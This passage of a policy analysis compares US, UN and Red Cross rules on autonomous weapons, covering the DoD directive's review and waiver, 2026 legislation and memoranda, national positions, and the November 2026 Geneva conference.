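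The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify. Scharre points out that it does not require the attack to be time-critical or saturating, so the Pentagon could put a supervised Aegis system on an uncrewed ship without special approval. Materiel can also have people inside it, as patrol boats and fighter aircraft do, and the crew of the Vincennes thought they were shooting at a fighter. It seems backwards to require more urgency for defending a crewed ship than for defending an empty one. A navy can more easily accept losing an empty ship, so it should be more willing to wait for a person to decide.

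### The senior review and its waiver

Other autonomous weapons must pass a review by three senior officials before formal development, and another before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

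Reviewers check at the first review that the design allows for human judgment, keeps to the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. At the second review, they check that tests were realistic and included enemy countermeasures, that operators are trained, and that there is evidence engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

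If the algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. This is a good safeguard against brittleness. The Pentagon could not use software it had approved for finding tanks in a desert to find lorries in a town without reviewing it again.

The review does not rule out any kind of target, so in principle even a weapon that searches for people without supervision could pass. Approval depends largely on how strict the three officials are. Outsiders can't easily judge that, though Congress requires an annual report on approvals and deployments through 2029.

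The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". In 2012, three officials had to request this together, but now any one of four can. The 2023 text no longer excludes the legal review from the waiver, but this probably matters less than it seems, because another section, which the waiver doesn't cover, also requires legal reviews. The basic requirements for human judgment and testing still apply under a waiver too. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver.

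### The dispute in Washington

In the memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told the Pentagon to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and gave it until 3 September to update the directive. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, saw "a lot more continuity here than change". But Breaking Defense noted that the safeguards would depend on the details of the new text.

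The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the memorandum immediately settled one issue from the Anthropic dispute, namely who controls a system after deployment. A "no-disable" clause favours the government over the supplier. The memorandum left the weapons rules to the new directive.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon. If the accident harmed an allied country, the United States might lose the use of bases there. His warning adds to the usual worry about software errors, because an enemy could benefit even from an error that destroyed nothing of military value.

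The 2023 text appears to be the latest version the Pentagon has published, so it is unclear whether the new version will restore the lost-communications clause or widen the exemptions.

ARI argued in April for a legal minimum of human involvement. Its proposed five-second rule treats Scharre's two exceptions differently. It would exempt time-critical defences as a category, but a weapon with no link would need a commander's waiver, because no one could have five seconds to decide. The waiver may be the proposal's weak point, because jamming is so common that commanders could end up granting waivers routinely.

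ARI also wants suppliers to certify their AI before they receive a contract. They would have to list representative training data, known failures and suitable uses on a standard form. This could help more than the five-second rule, which guarantees time but no information. A commander who learns from the form that a detector's training data included no snow can decide not to use it in winter. ARI's case for acting soon is also persuasive, because Congress will find it much harder to demand changes once the armed forces have bought a weapon and built their plans around it.

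In July, Just Security argued that the directive's definitions need an update, not a complete overhaul. The scattered-tanks example suggests that the directive could state how long an operator's selection of a group remains valid, or how far the group may spread before someone has to select it again.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its June draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review into law. Weapons would have to allow supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but would not bar its use in choosing nuclear targets.

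The draft's effect on a jammed weapon depends on how one reads it. If supervision must be possible throughout the attack, any weapon that keeps searching after losing its link would break the law. If the design need only include a way to intervene, a drone with an ordinary radio would comply even while the enemy was jamming it. A drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which had no antenna for receiving commands, would probably fail to comply on either reading.

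The provision would turn the directive into law, which would make it harder for the Pentagon to weaken the review, but the directive never required a person to approve each attack. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, therefore probably claim too much when they report that the provision would effectively override the president's order by blocking the removal of people from the kill chain. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it gave the job of checking the weapons to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two thirds. Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

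The Pentagon has been preparing to use more of these weapons. On 2 October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials set near-term deadlines for establishing it on 2 December. Hegseth also issued guidance to buy and field weapons that destroy drones more quickly, Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Many of those weapons could already avoid the senior review if a person supervised them and they protected a base or a ship.

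Errors in a target list could go undetected even if all of these rules for weapons were followed. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, including much of the software that recommends targets. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe a missile attack on a school that killed 175 people, most of them young girls, on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blames out-of-date information in the Maven targeting system, since the site was no longer part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If he is right, a person with a perfect link and plenty of time could still have approved the attack based on the same outdated record.

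### Ukraine, Russia, China and Israel

Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage is stricter than the US directive. The defence ministry's newest interceptor complies with the ban, but the reported tests near Bakhmut and in Crimea did not, so Ukraine seems to make exceptions.

Russia argues that existing international humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons. In earlier papers for the UN talks, it accepted that people should keep control but wanted each state to decide how. That position is loose enough to allow a drone that cannot receive commands. The attack on the petrol station is much harder to reconcile with the law that Russia cites.

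China's 2022 working paper for the same talks divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, has no human control at any stage, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon is always under human control, and people can suspend it at any time.

Many weapons fit neither China's description of an unacceptable weapon nor its description of an acceptable one. China bought the Harpy, for example, which does not learn and so lacks one of the five features of an unacceptable weapon. But it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it when it is flying without a link. China's position could therefore support either a very weak treaty or a very strong one. A ban that covered only weapons with all five features would require China to give up very little,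 since hardly any army would want one. A treaty that allowed only acceptable weapons would exclude almost any weapon that continues to search after jamming cuts its link.

Israel has long maintained in the UN talks that existing law is enough. Its practice is largely consistent with this, since it has never promised that a person will approve every attack, and state-owned IAI sells the Harpy as fully autonomous. Israel and Ukraine have both endorsed a non-binding 2023 American declaration on military AI. It calls for senior oversight, testing and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but not for a human in the loop.

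### "Context-appropriate human judgment and control"

The draft that government experts prepared for the 2026 UN conference uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". "Judgment" is the American term, while many supporters of a treaty prefer "control", which suggests that people can affect what the weapon does. The phrase requires both, but the amount can vary with the situation.

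In 2023 the same group of experts agreed that, to provide control, states should when necessary limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and train the operators. People can set all of these limits before launch, so the phrase probably does not require a working link throughout the attack.

"Context-appropriate" control could have opposite meanings when a weapon's link is jammed. It could mean enough control for the risks in the area. A weapon searching a busy road would then have to stop when it lost its link, because limits set earlier would not protect people driving past. Or it could mean only as much control as the situation allows, so jamming would lower the standard. A state that wanted to use the weapon would prefer the second meaning.

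The first meaning is more sensible, since the phrase would otherwise require the least when the weapon is hardest to correct. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating what a weapon must do when it can no longer reach its operator, as the 2012 directive did.

### The November 2026 conference

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November for their seventh review conference. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the effort for a legally binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

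The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a large majority was not enough. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia raised procedural objections as well as its argument about existing law. On 21 November the conference instead gave the group of experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument. States will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

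Ambassador Julien Thöni of Switzerland, who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts now have instructions to produce a text, but any party that blocked a binding treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

Leaving the legal force undecided may also affect the drafting. Governments might accept stricter wording if they expect it to be voluntary, then refuse to make it binding. Or they might weaken every clause in case it later becomes law.

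Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. Such a treaty would not need the consent of the United States or Russia, but it would not bind them unless they joined. It might still influence what other armies buy, but it would do little to reassure a government that fears an enemy has already taken humans out of the loop.

### Four cases under three sets of rules

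The table shows how the 2023 US directive, the UN draft and the Red Cross proposal apply to four uses of autonomy. The entries for the UN draft are the least certain because they depend heavily on what "context-appropriate" means.

| Use | US directive | UN draft | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic missile defence with a supervisor | Allowed without senior review for local defence | Allowed with suitable judgment and control | Allowed, with limits on area, duration and situation |
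| Terminal guidance to a target that a person selected | Allowed without senior review, if the weapon has no autonomous mode | Probably not covered, because a person selected the target | Not covered, unless the software switches to another target |
| A search for military radars without a link | Needs senior review | Allowed if the limits suit the area | Allowed with strict limits and a way for the weapon to disable itself |
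| A search for people without a link | Needs senior review, but not prohibited | Not specifically prohibited | Prohibited |

The three sets of rules hardly differ on missile defence and terminal guidance, the two uses that provide the best evidence for Scharre's exceptions. A state could accept the Red Cross proposal and keep both uses.

For radars, the directive and the Red Cross's position differ mainly in who sets the limits and how strict they are. Under the directive, American officials could approve a weapon to search an area where there are some civilians, if they found the risk acceptable. The Red Cross would allow the search only where there are no civilians, which would permit most searches for warships' radars at sea but not an attack on a radar beside a block of flats.

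The sharpest disagreement is over weapons that target people. The directive excludes human targets from its exemption for urgent defence, so its drafters evidently saw a special risk in targeting people. Yet it lets senior officials approve a weapon that searches for people without supervision, even when nothing is urgent. A rule that jammed weapons must not select new targets would prevent this for weapons that normally have a communications link, but not for those without one, such as the Zaporizhzhia drone. A rule against unsupervised searches for people would cover both kinds of weapon.
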